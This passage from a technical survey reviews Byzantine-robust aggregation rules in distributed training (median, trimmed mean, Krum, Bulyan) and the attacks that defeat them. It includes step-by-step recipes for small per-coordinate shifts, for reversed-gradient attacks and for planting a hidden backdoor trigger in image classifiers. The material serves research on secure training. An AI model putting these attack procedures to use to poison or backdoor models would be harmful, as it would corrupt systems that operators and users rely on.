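The term 1/√(ns) is the ordinary error of learning from ns examples, and it would remain if every worker were honest. The term f/(n√s) comes from the Byzantine workers, and is their share of the workers, f/n, multiplied by the noise in one worker's gradient, which is of order 1/√s. The two terms are equal when f = √n, so ten Byzantine workers out of 100 roughly double the error. If the Byzantine share stays at 10%, f/(n√s) stays at a tenth of a single worker's error, however many workers are added.

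The extra 1/s term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. When a worker averages over s examples, the spread and skewness of its gradient each shrink like 1/√s. The gap between median and mean is proportional to their product, so it shrinks like 1/s. Adding workers does not reduce this gap, because every honest worker's gradient has the same skew. With 1,000 workers, 50 of them Byzantine, and 100 examples each, the three terms are about 0.005, 0.003 and 0.01, so the skewness term is the largest. With 10,000 examples each, they are about 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0001.

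Both results require smooth losses and a bounded set of possible parameters. For the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues also assumed that very large partial derivatives are exponentially rare and that an upper bound on f is available. If the server trims more than it needs to, the error bound grows because b replaces f in the first term. The median requires only bounded variance and skewness, and the server can compute it without f. For non-convex losses, the same expressions bound the length of the gradient at the best point reached during training.

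Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than order f/(n√s) + 1/√(ns). To see why the first term is unavoidable, suppose that 10% of the workers are Byzantine and that honest values in one coordinate follow a normal distribution with one of two possible means, 0.28 standard deviations apart. The two distributions overlap so much that Byzantine workers can choose values that make the server receive exactly the same overall distribution in both cases. The server's estimate must then be wrong by at least 0.14 standard deviations in one of the cases, however many workers there are.

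The trimmed mean matches this lower bound, so Yin and colleagues called it "order-optimal" for strongly convex losses. The median matches the bound when s is at least of order n. The earlier method of Chen and colleagues does not match it, because its first term is √(f/n)/√s, about three times the bound's first term when 10% of the workers are Byzantine.

### What "order-optimal" leaves out

A result about order ignores constant factors, which can be large, and these rates also leave out logarithms and the dimension d. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, wrote out the dependence on d for the error in the gradient:

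| | Byzantine term | Sampling term | Skewness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | f√d/(n√s) | d/√(ns) | √d/s |
| Trimmed mean | fd/(n√s) | d/√(ns) | none |
| Lower bound | f/(n√s) | √d/√(ns) | none |

For a model with a million parameters, the median's Byzantine term is 1,000 times the lower bound, and the trimmed mean's is a million times the lower bound. Both terms are upper bounds, so the true errors may be much smaller. Yin and colleagues recommended the two rules only for low dimensions, and estimators whose Byzantine error does not grow with the dimension d already existed.

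The median's theorem also has a condition that rules out large models:

$$\frac{f}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{d \,\log(1 + ns\hat{L}D)}{n - f}} + \frac{0.4748\,S}{\sqrt{s}} < \frac{1}{2} .$$

Here S bounds the skewness, L̂ measures how quickly the partial derivatives can change, and D is the diameter of the parameter space. The square-root term alone must be less than one half, so n must exceed 4d times the logarithm. A model with a million parameters would need more than four million workers, even if all of them were honest. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition.

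Guaranteeing a small gradient has a further limitation for non-convex losses. The gradient is small near a minimum, but also near a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. Yin and colleagues showed in 2019 that Byzantine workers can create a fake minimum near a saddle point and trap training there, even if the server uses a robust rule. They proposed shifting the parameters by random amounts and checking whether training then moves away.

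### Experiments with mislabelled digits

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST with an attack that produces no extreme values. The Byzantine workers replaced each digit's label y with 9 − y, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8, and then computed their gradients as usual. Test accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | n | f | Average, no attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
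| Logistic regression | 40 | 2 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 1 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

When one worker in ten mislabelled its data, the network trained with averaging lost 17 points, and the trimmed mean recovered about 13 of them. The comparison doesn't include a run of the median or the trimmed mean without an attack, so the rule itself may have caused some of the remaining loss. The logistic regression model has about 7,850 parameters and was trained with 40 workers, far fewer than the median's theorem requires for a model of that size. The median still worked, which suggests that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary.

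In another experiment, ten workers each trained a logistic regression model on their own data and sent it to the server once. One worker had random labels. The median of the ten models reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for their average and 91.8% for the average without an attack. The attacker did not adapt the attack to the aggregation rule in either experiment.

### A large change in one coordinate

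Euclidean distance adds up squared differences over all the coordinates. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, objected that such a total cannot distinguish a small difference in every coordinate from a huge difference in one. A difference of σ in each of d coordinates gives a distance of √d·σ, and so does a difference of √d·σ in a single coordinate. (For distances based on another p-norm, the hidden change is of order d^(1/p).)

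In the earlier example with a million coordinates and σ = 0.1, an honest gradient lies about 100 from the true one, so two honest gradients lie about 141 apart. An attacker who knows the true gradient sends a copy of it with 100 added to one coordinate. This vector lies √(100² + 100²), or about 141, from an honest one. It is therefore about as far from the honest gradients as they are from each other, even though one of its coordinates is off by 1,000 standard deviations.

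Colluding workers can do more damage. With n = 25 and f = 5, Krum scores each vector by summing its squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. Suppose all five Byzantine workers send the true gradient with x added to one coordinate. Each Byzantine vector has four identical copies at distance zero and its other 14 neighbours are honest, so its score is about 14 × (10,000 + x²). An honest worker's score is about 18 × 20,000 when x is above 100. Krum therefore selects a Byzantine vector if x is below about 125, which at a learning rate of 0.1 lets the attackers shift one parameter by up to about 12.5 in a single round.

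This is consistent with Krum's theorem, which for these n and f applies only if the true gradient is longer than about 1,130. An error of 125 at right angles to such a gradient turns it by only about 6°. El Mhamdi and colleagues concluded that convergence is not enough, because the loss of a neural network has many places where training can settle, and an attacker can use the hidden coordinate to steer training to a bad one. They built a simple attack that does this and reported that it was highly effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

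The same attack does little against the coordinate-wise median. Five huge values among 25 move the median of that coordinate by only about 0.3σ, or 0.03. But the attacker can do this in every coordinate at once, and shifts of 0.03 in a million coordinates form a vector of length 30. This is why the median's Byzantine term has a factor of √d.

### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan, which first uses a distance-based rule to choose vectors and then combines them coordinate by coordinate. The rule for the first stage can be Krum, the geometric median or another Byzantine-resilient rule. As *FedGraM* (2025) restates the procedure, the server does the following:

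1. It applies the first-stage rule to the received vectors and finds the vector closest to the output. With Krum, this is the output itself.
2. It moves that vector to a selection set and repeats the first step on the rest, until it has selected θ = n − 2f vectors.
3. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the θ selected values and averages the θ − 2f values closest to that median.

The last step is a stricter version of mean around median. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so the selection set has at least 2f + 3 vectors. At most f of them are Byzantine, so honest values are the majority in every coordinate. A Byzantine value therefore enters the average only if it is about as close to the median as honest values are. The requirement on n limits Bulyan to five Byzantine workers out of 25, compared with 11 for Krum and 12 for the median.

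The seven workers in the first table are just enough for Bulyan with f = 1. With Krum as the first-stage rule, the server selects workers 6, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Three vectors remain, and Krum's formula now gives each of them 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours, so all three tie. The server selects worker 4 because it has the lowest worker number. If the hostile worker had the lowest number of the three, the server would have selected it instead, but the last step would still have discarded its values, −6 and 3. The output is (1.3, −2.0), compared with an honest average of (1.1, −1.9).

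*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* describes a version that avoids such ties by selecting only n − 2f − 2 vectors. Each selection then has at least 2f + 3 vectors available, as Krum's theorem requires. The final average covers n − 4f − 2 values, so it is just the median when n = 4f + 3. The paper's experiments had 15 workers and used Bulyan for f = 3 but not for f = 6, because of the computation it requires. With f = 6, Bulyan would have needed 27 workers in any case.

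Bulyan takes on the order of n²d operations, like Krum, because the server can compute the distances once and reuse them for every selection. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* bounds the error in each coordinate to order 1/√d times the standard deviation of the whole gradient. If the noise is spread evenly across coordinates, this is about σ, the standard deviation of honest values in one coordinate. A distance-based rule can allow an error √d times as large in a single coordinate.

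In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, El Mhamdi and colleagues found that Bulyan withstood the attack that had defeated the earlier rules. Training converged as if the server had used only honest gradients, although it needed larger batches. Without attackers, Bulyan slowed training down, as expected of a rule that averages only five of 25 values per coordinate when f = 5. To address this, the same researchers introduced a faster variant, multi-Bulyan, in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019). They proved that it keeps a fraction (n − f)/n of the speed of averaging, or 80% in this case.

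These experiments are weaker evidence for Bulyan than they appear. The attack hides a large error in one coordinate, and any coordinate-wise rule, including Bulyan's last step used alone, would remove it.

### The position at the end of 2018

By the end of 2018, attackers seemed to have little leeway left. The trimmed mean matched a lower bound, at least in its dependence on f, n and s, and El Mhamdi and colleagues called the leeway under Bulyan "narrow". Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues also built robust rules into *AGGREGATHOR*, a software framework for distributed training.

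This confidence was based on tests with random noise, enormous reversed gradients, flipped bits, wrong labels and single displaced coordinates. The attacker in these tests never calculated how far it could move every coordinate while staying within the spread of the honest values. Bulyan's bound permits an error of order σ in each coordinate. Over a million coordinates, these errors can combine into an error vector of length 1,000σ, which is as long as the noise in an honest worker's gradient.

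## 2019: Attacks that stay within the spread of honest gradients

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, calculated how far attackers can move every coordinate at once without standing out from the honest workers. They found that attackers who shift each coordinate by about one standard deviation can ruin training under Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. The attackers can send the same vector against all three rules, and they do not need to see what the honest workers send.

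They argued that earlier work on attacks and defences had assumed an attacker must change at least one parameter by a large amount to do any harm. This assumption had some basis, since SGD tolerates small random errors and often converges better with a little added noise. But random errors point in different directions from one round to the next and largely cancel. If an attacker pushes the parameters the same way in every round, the changes accumulate, as *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* notes about such attacks.

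### How far a hostile value can go

In this version, each worker trains on its own share of the data and sends the server the resulting parameters instead of a gradient. The two are equivalent after a single local step. All workers draw their data from the same source. The attacker controls f of the workers, or only their connections to the server.

Consider one coordinate, and suppose that the honest values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (Baruch and colleagues derive normality from the assumption that workers' samples are independent and identically distributed. That does not follow, but values averaged over a large mini-batch are usually close to normal.) The attacker wants the median to land on a value of its own, μ + zσ, with z as large as possible. All f hostile workers send this value. If enough honest workers happen to lie even further out, more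 than half of all the values are at or above μ + zσ, and so is the median. The attack therefore has four steps:

1. The hostile workers compute their updates honestly, pool them, and calculate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in each coordinate j.
2. They count the honest workers they need on their side, $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$.
3. They find the largest z for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n},$$

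where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean.

4. They all send $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$ in every coordinate.

With 24 hostile workers out of 50, a majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers with values above its own. The other 48 workers make up 48/50 = 0.96 of the total, for which the normal distribution gives z = 1.75. If two honest values lie above μ + 1.75σ, the sorted list has 24 honest values, then 24 hostile ones, then two honest ones. The 25th and 26th values are both hostile, so the median is μ + 1.75σ.

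The sign is arbitrary, and μ − 1.75σ would pass just as well. The attack makes no use of the direction of the gradient.

That is the calculation in the February 2019 preprint, and it contains a slip. Only 26 of the 50 workers are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one worker, when the attacker needs two. The version submitted to NeurIPS, the conference formerly called NIPS, evidently divides by the number of honest workers. One of the referees' reports that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper restates its condition as

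$$\Phi(z) \le \frac{n-f-s}{n-f} .$$

In the example this gives 24/26, or about 0.923, and z falls to 1.43. The second formula is better because, with normal values, at least two of the 26 honest workers lie beyond 1.43σ in about 60% of coordinates, compared with only about 28% for 1.75σ. When too few honest values lie far enough out, the attack still moves the median a long way from the mean, because the median then falls on or beside the largest honest values.

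The permitted shift depends heavily on how many workers the attacker controls:

| n | f | z, preprint formula | z, NeurIPS formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 51 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 51 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The last two rows match the preprint's experiments, which used shifts of 1.5σ and 1σ. The preprint justified these shifts by citing the 1.75 from its example and allowing some room for error, but almost half the workers in that example are hostile. The attackers in the experiments were therefore sending values too far out to become the median of all the workers' values. The attack still worked, so something else must explain its success.

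Estimating μ and σ from the hostile workers alone seems precise enough. With 12 hostile workers, as in the experiments, the estimated mean is typically off by σ/√12, or about 0.29σ. Baruch and colleagues say the attacker must control a "representative portion" of the workers, and one referee asked how large that is. The referee also noted that the submission did not specify whether the hostile workers in the experiments had access to the others' data. The algorithm in the preprint takes only the hostile workers' parameters as input.

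### Why three different rules accept the same vector

Baruch and colleagues use the name "trimmed mean" for the last step of Bulyan, which averages the n − 2f values nearest to the median. With 24 hostile workers out of 50, this step averages only two values. If the median came from the attacker, both values did too, and the output is exactly what the attacker sent. Baruch and colleagues expected similar results for the other variants, including the version by Yin and colleagues, which cuts f values from each end.

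With fewer attackers, the rule fails more gradually. If ten of 51 workers are hostile and all send μ + σ, and the honest values are normally distributed, the median rises by only about 0.3σ. The hostile values are then about 0.7σ above the median, closer to it than many of the low honest values. The rule keeps 31 values, including all ten hostile ones, and about 14 of the 20 honest values it discards are on the low side, so its output is about 0.5σ too high. The version of Yin and colleagues would do somewhat better, with an error of about 0.3σ.

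Krum compares whole vectors, and the attack exploits the noise in the honest ones. Suppose each of d coordinates has honest variance σ². Two honest vectors then have an expected squared distance of 2dσ², because both contain noise. The hostile vector contains no noise of its own apart from the estimation error, only the shift, so its expected squared distance from an honest vector is

$$(1 + z^2)\, d\sigma^2 .$$

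For any z below 1, the hostile vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another, so Krum would select it even if only one worker sent it.

Sending identical copies helps the attacker further, since the copies are at distance zero from each other. With n = 51 and f = 10, Krum scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours, and selects the vector with the lowest score. At z = 1, a hostile vector has nine copies and 30 honest vectors as neighbours, so it scores about 60dσ², while an honest vector scores about 78dσ². The copies let the attacker raise z to about 1.26 before Krum starts to select honest vectors. Krum's proof had already covered the selection of a hostile vector that is about as close to honest vectors as they are to each other.

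Bulyan uses Krum to fill its selection set, so it collects hostile vectors first. In the same example, it would select nine of the ten hostile vectors before any honest one. The selection set holds 31 vectors, so attackers who make up a fifth of the workers can make up almost a third of the set. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, as in some of the experiments, they can make up 12 of 27, or 44%. Bulyan's final step is then in nearly the same situation as the median in the example with 24 of 50. For ten hostile workers and z = 1, the output is 0.7σ to 0.8σ too high in each coordinate. This is consistent with the error of order σ per coordinate that El Mhamdi and colleagues had proved for Bulyan.

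### The experiments

Baruch and colleagues followed the set-up of the Bulyan experiments and used two networks:

| | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | one hidden layer of 100 units | seven-layer convolutional network |
| Parameters | almost 80,000 | about 1 million |
| Passes through the data | 150 | 400 |
| Accuracy without attack or defence | 96.1% | 59.6% |

The experiments divided the training data among 51 workers, the fewest with which Bulyan tolerates 12 hostile ones. The reported accuracies are the highest the model reached on the test data at any point in training, which favours the defences.

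They began by measuring how large a shift a network can stand. Every worker added z standard deviations to every parameter, and the server averaged the results. The accuracy in per cent was:

| Shift z | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 20.9 |
| 1.5 | 77.8 | 17.5 |

A shift of half a standard deviation cut the CIFAR10 network's accuracy by more than half. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference between the data sets to how much the workers' gradients vary. On an easy task, the gradients soon point in similar directions, so σ is small and a shift of zσ moves the parameters very little. The gradients differ more on a harder task, which lets the attacker make a larger shift.

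In the main CIFAR10 experiment, 20% of the workers were hostile and sent z = 1. The table sets the relative loss of accuracy beside the shift in each coordinate that the calculations above predict:

| Rule | Predicted shift | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.2σ | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% |
| Bulyan | 0.7σ to 0.8σ | 52% |
| Krum | 1σ | 66% |

A loss of 66% leaves Krum with an accuracy of about 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. This is close to the 20.9% in the earlier test, in which every worker was shifted by 1σ. We would expect such similar results if the server selected a hostile vector in almost every round.

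The only baseline is averaging without an attack, and the comparison doesn't include Krum without one. Krum learns more slowly than averaging even when every worker is honest, so the attack may not have caused all of its drop in accuracy. Krum's accuracy closely matches that of the shifted workers, though, which suggests that the attack caused most of the drop.

Krum's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell by 33% when only 5% of the workers, two or three out of 51, were hostile. When 10% were hostile, all three robust rules lost a good deal of accuracy.

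On MNIST, 12 hostile workers used z = 1.5. Krum again did worst, followed by Bulyan, the trimmed mean and averaging. A model of independent noise does not fully explain this result. Under that model, a hostile vector has a Krum score of about 84dσ² and an honest one about 74dσ², so Krum should have chosen an honest vector, but Baruch and colleagues report that it chose the hostile one. The model also predicts that the trimmed mean would do about as well as averaging, but it did worse. The updates of real networks evidently differ from independent noise in ways that helped the attacker.

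One referee called the experiments "oversimplified" because they used only small data sets and one fixed arrangement of workers. The CIFAR10 network was also weak for its time, when good networks classified well over 90% of those images correctly. The conference version of *A Little Is Enough* adds CIFAR100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

### Why averaging did best

Averaging weights every worker's vector equally, so hostile vectors influence the result only in proportion to their share of the workers. On MNIST, 24% of the workers were hostile, so shifting their vectors by 1.5σ moved the average by 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.36σ. The robust rules discarded honest vectors and kept hostile ones, which raised the attackers' influence above their share.

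Returning to averaging would not protect the server, because a single worker can still set the average to any value by sending a huge vector. The attacker also does not need to know which rule the server uses. Baruch and colleagues suggest a mixed attack, in which one hostile worker sends a huge vector and the rest send small shifts. If the server averages, the huge vector controls the model. A robust rule discards that vector, but the attacker loses only one worker's contribution.

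### Planting a backdoor

Baruch and colleagues thought that preventing convergence was "not very interesting", because the attacker gains nothing from it and the operator will notice that training has failed and can look for the culprits by excluding groups of workers. A referee objected that a company might gain a great deal by ruining a competitor's model. Baruch and colleagues were more concerned with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that the trained model shows only on inputs the attacker has chosen, so the operator sees a model that works.

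For this purpose, the attacker uses the permitted range differently. It no longer pushes every parameter to the edge of the range, and instead searches inside the range for parameters that produce the backdoor. The hostile workers start from their estimated mean $\mu$ and train a model v to minimise

$$\alpha\, \ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\, \ell_\Delta , \qquad \ell_\Delta = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left( \frac{v_j - \mu_j}{\max(z\sigma_j,\, 10^{-5})} \right)^2 .$$

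The first term is the ordinary training loss, computed on the backdoor inputs with the attacker's labels. The second penalises each parameter's squared distance from the mean, in units of its permitted shift. A parameter that moves by half the permitted shift adds 0.25, and one that moves by three times the shift adds 9. The constant 10⁻⁵ prevents division by a number close to zero. After training, the attacker moves any parameter still outside the permitted range back to the nearest end, $\mu_j \pm z\sigma_j$, and all the hostile workers send the result.

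The weight α balances the two aims. If it is too large, the parameters move too far and the server discards them, so the attacker should use the smallest α that still plants the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had used a similar combined loss in 2018 to plant backdoors in federated learning, where workers hold different kinds of data, so an unusual update is less suspicious. Baruch and colleagues addressed the harder case where all honest workers sample from the same source.

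In the experiments, 12 of the 51 workers were hostile, and both α and z were 0.2. One version of the attack tried to make the model assign a single training image to the next class in the list. The network gave the image the attacker's label more than 95% of the time during training, including in the round with the best overall accuracy. On MNIST, overall accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point under every aggregation rule. On CIFAR10, it dropped from 59.6% to 57.9% with the trimmed mean and to about 54% with Krum and Bulyan.

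The other version used a pattern. In each round the attacker took 1,000 random images, turned the top-left square of 5 × 5 pixels to full brightness, and trained the model to label them all 0. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary images and the share of marked images that the model labelled 0, both in per cent:

| Rule | Ordinary, MNIST | Ordinary, CIFAR10 | Marked, MNIST | Marked, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
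| Averaging, no attack | 96.1 | 59.6 | – | – |
| Averaging | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |

On MNIST the attack barely affected ordinary accuracy, and it worked on nearly every marked image under all three robust rules. On CIFAR10 it lowered ordinary accuracy by four to eight percentage points. An operator training a model for a new task would have no baseline accuracy to compare against and would probably not suspect an attack.

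A shift of 0.2σ is far smaller than in the other experiments, which makes the malicious vector very hard to reject. Under independent noise, its expected squared distance from an honest vector is 1.04dσ², about half the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. Averaging again diluted the attack, to less than 0.05σ, and the backdoor failed completely on CIFAR10. But when the attackers raised z to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, the model trained with averaging labelled every marked image 0 and still classified 95.6% of ordinary images correctly.

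### Is the result a tautology?

The first NeurIPS referee, playing "devil's advocate", summarised the paper's message as "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work" and asked whether this was somehow a tautology. Every theorem about a robust rule has premises and guarantees nothing when they fail. The referee wanted an analysis of what was wrong, and suspected that the variance among honest workers was too high for robust statistics to work.

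For Krum, the referee was right about the logic, because the experiment does not contradict the theorem. The theorem assumes that η√d·σ < ‖g‖, and η is about 19.6 when n = 51 and f = 10. If that assumption had held, the gradient would have been at least 19.6 times as long as the attacker's shift at z = 1, which has length √d·σ. Such a shift turns the update by at most 3° and would hardly slow training. Krum lost two thirds of its accuracy, so the assumption must have failed by a wide margin.

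The CIFAR10 experiment showed that the theorem's premise can fail for an ordinary network on a standard data set, which nobody could have deduced from the theorem itself. Blanchard and colleagues knew that the premise fails close to a minimum, but had suggested that training would at least reach a region where the loss is almost flat. In the experiment, accuracy never rose above about 20%. The region in which Krum has no guarantee therefore includes models that are close to useless, and training under attack never left it.

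The objection fits the trimmed mean less well, because the bound of Yin and colleagues does not assume anything about the length of the gradient. The bound allows an error in each coordinate of order f/n times σ, the noise of one worker. When a fifth of the workers are hostile, the attack produces an error of about 0.3σ in each coordinate. The theorem is correct and may well apply, but in a model with a million parameters, these errors add up to a vector of length 300σ.

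The referee's complaint about the missing analysis is more convincing. The preprint never compares the noise in the honest updates with the length of the gradient during training, so readers cannot use it to predict which networks or batch sizes are vulnerable. A second referee also asked for a simple rule for predicting this. The conference abstract at least states that the attack is possible "if the empirical variance between the gradients of workers is high enough". Later evidence supports the referee's suspicion about the cause. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* reports that worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its past gradients, lowers the ratio of noise to gradient length and counters this attack.

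The preprint's claim to defeat "all existing defenses" was too broad. The second referee pointed to Draco, a 2018 method that Baruch and colleagues did not test. In Draco, several workers compute each gradient. Honest copies match exactly, so even a small change to one copy can be detected. But with 12 hostile workers, each gradient needs 25 copies, so 51 workers could compute only two distinct gradients per round.

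NeurIPS accepted the paper. The review summary called the attack strong and useful, and asked for a more detailed threat model because some of the defeated methods "may still be robust on their original setting".

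## 2019: Attacks that reverse the direction of the update

The attack of Baruch and colleagues shifts the parameters without regard to the direction of the gradient. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta designed an attack that uses the direction. All the Byzantine workers send the average of the honest gradients, reversed and multiplied by a constant ε:

$$u = -\frac{\epsilon}{n-f} \sum_{\text{honest } i} g_i .$$

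The attacker aims to make the server take a step that raises the loss. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta called this attack inner product manipulation and used it to defeat the coordinate-wise median and Krum.

### A bounded error can still point the wrong way

Let g be the true gradient and F the server's output. A small step lowers the loss only if the inner product ⟨g, F⟩ is positive. Many guarantees limit the distance between F and g instead. If that distance is at most r, then

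$$\langle g, F \rangle \;\ge\; \|g\|\,\big(\|g\| - r\big),$$

which ensures descent only while the gradient is longer than r.

Suppose a model has one parameter and r is 0.5. If the true gradient is 2, the output lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and any value in that range reduces the loss. If the true gradient is 0.3, the output can be anything from −0.2 to 0.8, and an attacker who can make it −0.2 increases the loss. As the model approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks but the noise that r depends on usually remains, so the update becomes easier to reverse.

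### Two examples with one parameter

*Fall of Empires* gives a small example for each rule. In the example for the median, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1. The median satisfies its theoretical guarantee, because −0.1 is an honest value, but it has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

For Krum, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.217. Three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. With n = 9 and f = 3, each score adds up the squared distances to the four nearest values:

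| Value | Four nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (three hostile workers) | −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.02 | 0.0244 |
| 0 | 0.02, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | 0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | 0.02, 0.26, 0, 0.38 | 0.1060 |
| 0.26 | 0.14, 0.38, 0.02, 0.5 | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | 0.26, 0.5, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.2160 |
| 0.5 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.4320 |

Krum outputs −0.1. The median of the same nine values is 0.02, which has the right sign.

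The size of the hostile values affects Krum but not the median. In the median example, replacing −4 and −2 with −4,000,000 and −2,000,000 would not change the output, because the median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it. Krum penalises distance from other values. If the three hostile workers sent −0.3, their score would rise to 0.1924 and Krum would output the honest value 0.14. They can go down to about −0.22 before Krum switches to the honest value.

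### The theorem about the median

The theorem covers the worst case for the median, n = 2f + 1. It assumes that all honest gradients have the same mean g and a variance of at least σ² in each coordinate. If

$$\max_j |g_j| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}},$$

then Byzantine workers can make the inner product of g and the average output negative. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the bound is σ/√12, or about 0.29σ.

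The proof generalises the example by considering a coordinate where g is positive. The f Byzantine workers send values below every honest one, so the median becomes the lowest honest value. The proof then uses a bound from order statistics to show that the lowest of the n − f honest values is, on average, at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below the mean.

That last step isn't valid for every distribution. Suppose each honest value is 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.01, which is less than 0.29σ (about 0.029), so the theorem's condition holds. But no honest value is negative, and the median lies between honest values, so no attack can make it negative. The theorem needs a further assumption that excludes such skewed noise.

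Gradients averaged over a mini-batch are usually much closer to a normal distribution, and the danger is then greater than the theorem implies. The lowest of 13 normal values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attackers can reverse any coordinate whose true slope is below 1.67σ.

### The theorem about Krum

Krum's worst case is n = 2f + 3. Write $\bar g_H$ for the average of the honest gradients. The theorem assumes that every honest gradient lies within a distance $\|\bar g_H\|$ of this average, and that any two honest gradients are at least β apart. The Byzantine workers all send $-\epsilon\,\bar g_H$, with ε small enough that $\epsilon\|\bar g_H\| \le \beta$. If

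$$n - f > \frac{2(\epsilon+2)^2}{\epsilon^2} + 2 ,$$

Krum outputs the hostile vector.

The proof compares the scores of hostile and honest vectors. Each vector has n − f − 2 = f + 1 neighbours. A hostile vector has f − 1 identical copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add to its score. Each is at most $(2+\epsilon)\|\bar g_H\|$ away, so the score is at most $2(2+\epsilon)^2\|\bar g_H\|^2$. An honest vector's f + 1 neighbours are all at least $\epsilon\|\bar g_H\|$ away, so its score is at least $(f+1)\epsilon^2\|\bar g_H\|^2$. This lower bound grows with f, so with enough workers the honest scores must be higher.

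For ε = 0.1, the theorem requires 885 honest workers and 882 Byzantine ones. The experiments had 14 honest workers and 11 Byzantine ones, so the theorem does not explain their results.

The model of independent noise from the previous section, in which two honest vectors have an expected squared distance of 2dσ², comes closer. The expected squared distance between a hostile vector and an honest one is now

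$$(1+\epsilon)^2\|g\|^2 + \Big(1 + \frac{2\epsilon + \epsilon^2}{n-f}\Big)\, d\sigma^2 .$$

With 11 Byzantine workers out of 25, ten of a hostile vector's 12 nearest neighbours are copies of itself, at distance zero. Its score therefore includes only two distances of this kind, while an honest vector's score is the sum of 12 distances of 2dσ². At ε = 0.1, the hostile vector is selected as long as the gradient's length is less than about 3.0 times √d·σ, the length of the noise in one honest vector. The limit falls to about 1.6 times at ε = 1 and about 0.14 times at ε = 10, so a small reversed vector works for much more of training than a large one.

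None of this contradicts the 2017 theorem about Krum, whose premise here requires a gradient at least 58.6 times as long as the noise.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using 25 workers with mini-batches of 50 images each. In every round, they randomly chose 12 workers to be hostile when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum, the most that each rule can in theory tolerate. The attack began only after training had made some progress, in one case at the 100th pass through the data. Each result is the average of ten runs.

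| ε | Median, 12 hostile | Krum, 11 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | withstood the attack | – |
| 0 | stopped making progress | – |
| 0.1 | failed | failed |
| 0.5 | – | failed |
| 1 | – | failed |
| 10 | failed | withstood the attack |

The results for Krum fit the estimate above. The median's failure at ε = 0 surprised Xie and colleagues, who suggested that even harmless-looking vectors might increase the variance of the updates. A simpler explanation is that 12 identical values among 25 include the median whenever at least one honest value lies on each side of them. At ε = 0 the server receives 12 zeros per coordinate, so the median is exactly zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. If the true slope is small compared with the noise, that happens in only about one coordinate in 4,000, so the model barely moves.

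By the same argument, at ε = 0.1 the median equals the hostile value in nearly every coordinate, and the model moves uphill at a tenth of its normal speed. Small reversed vectors therefore defeat the median too, at least when almost half the workers send them. Large ones do more damage because they push the median to the most extreme honest value. A negative ε makes the hostile vectors point in the direction of descent, so surviving ε = −10 is weak evidence of robustness.

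Plain averaging would have withstood the attack on Krum. If 11 of 25 workers send −0.1 times the honest average, the overall average is still about 0.52 times the honest one, and training continues at half speed. If 12 workers send −10 times the honest average (ε = 10), the overall average is about −4.3 times the honest one. To be sure of success, an attacker must therefore know, or guess, which rule the server uses, whereas Baruch's attackers could send the same vector against three robust rules.

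### Why earlier tests had missed this

Blanchard and colleagues (2017) and Xie and colleagues (2018) had tried reversed gradients, but only greatly enlarged ones, which Krum can detect.

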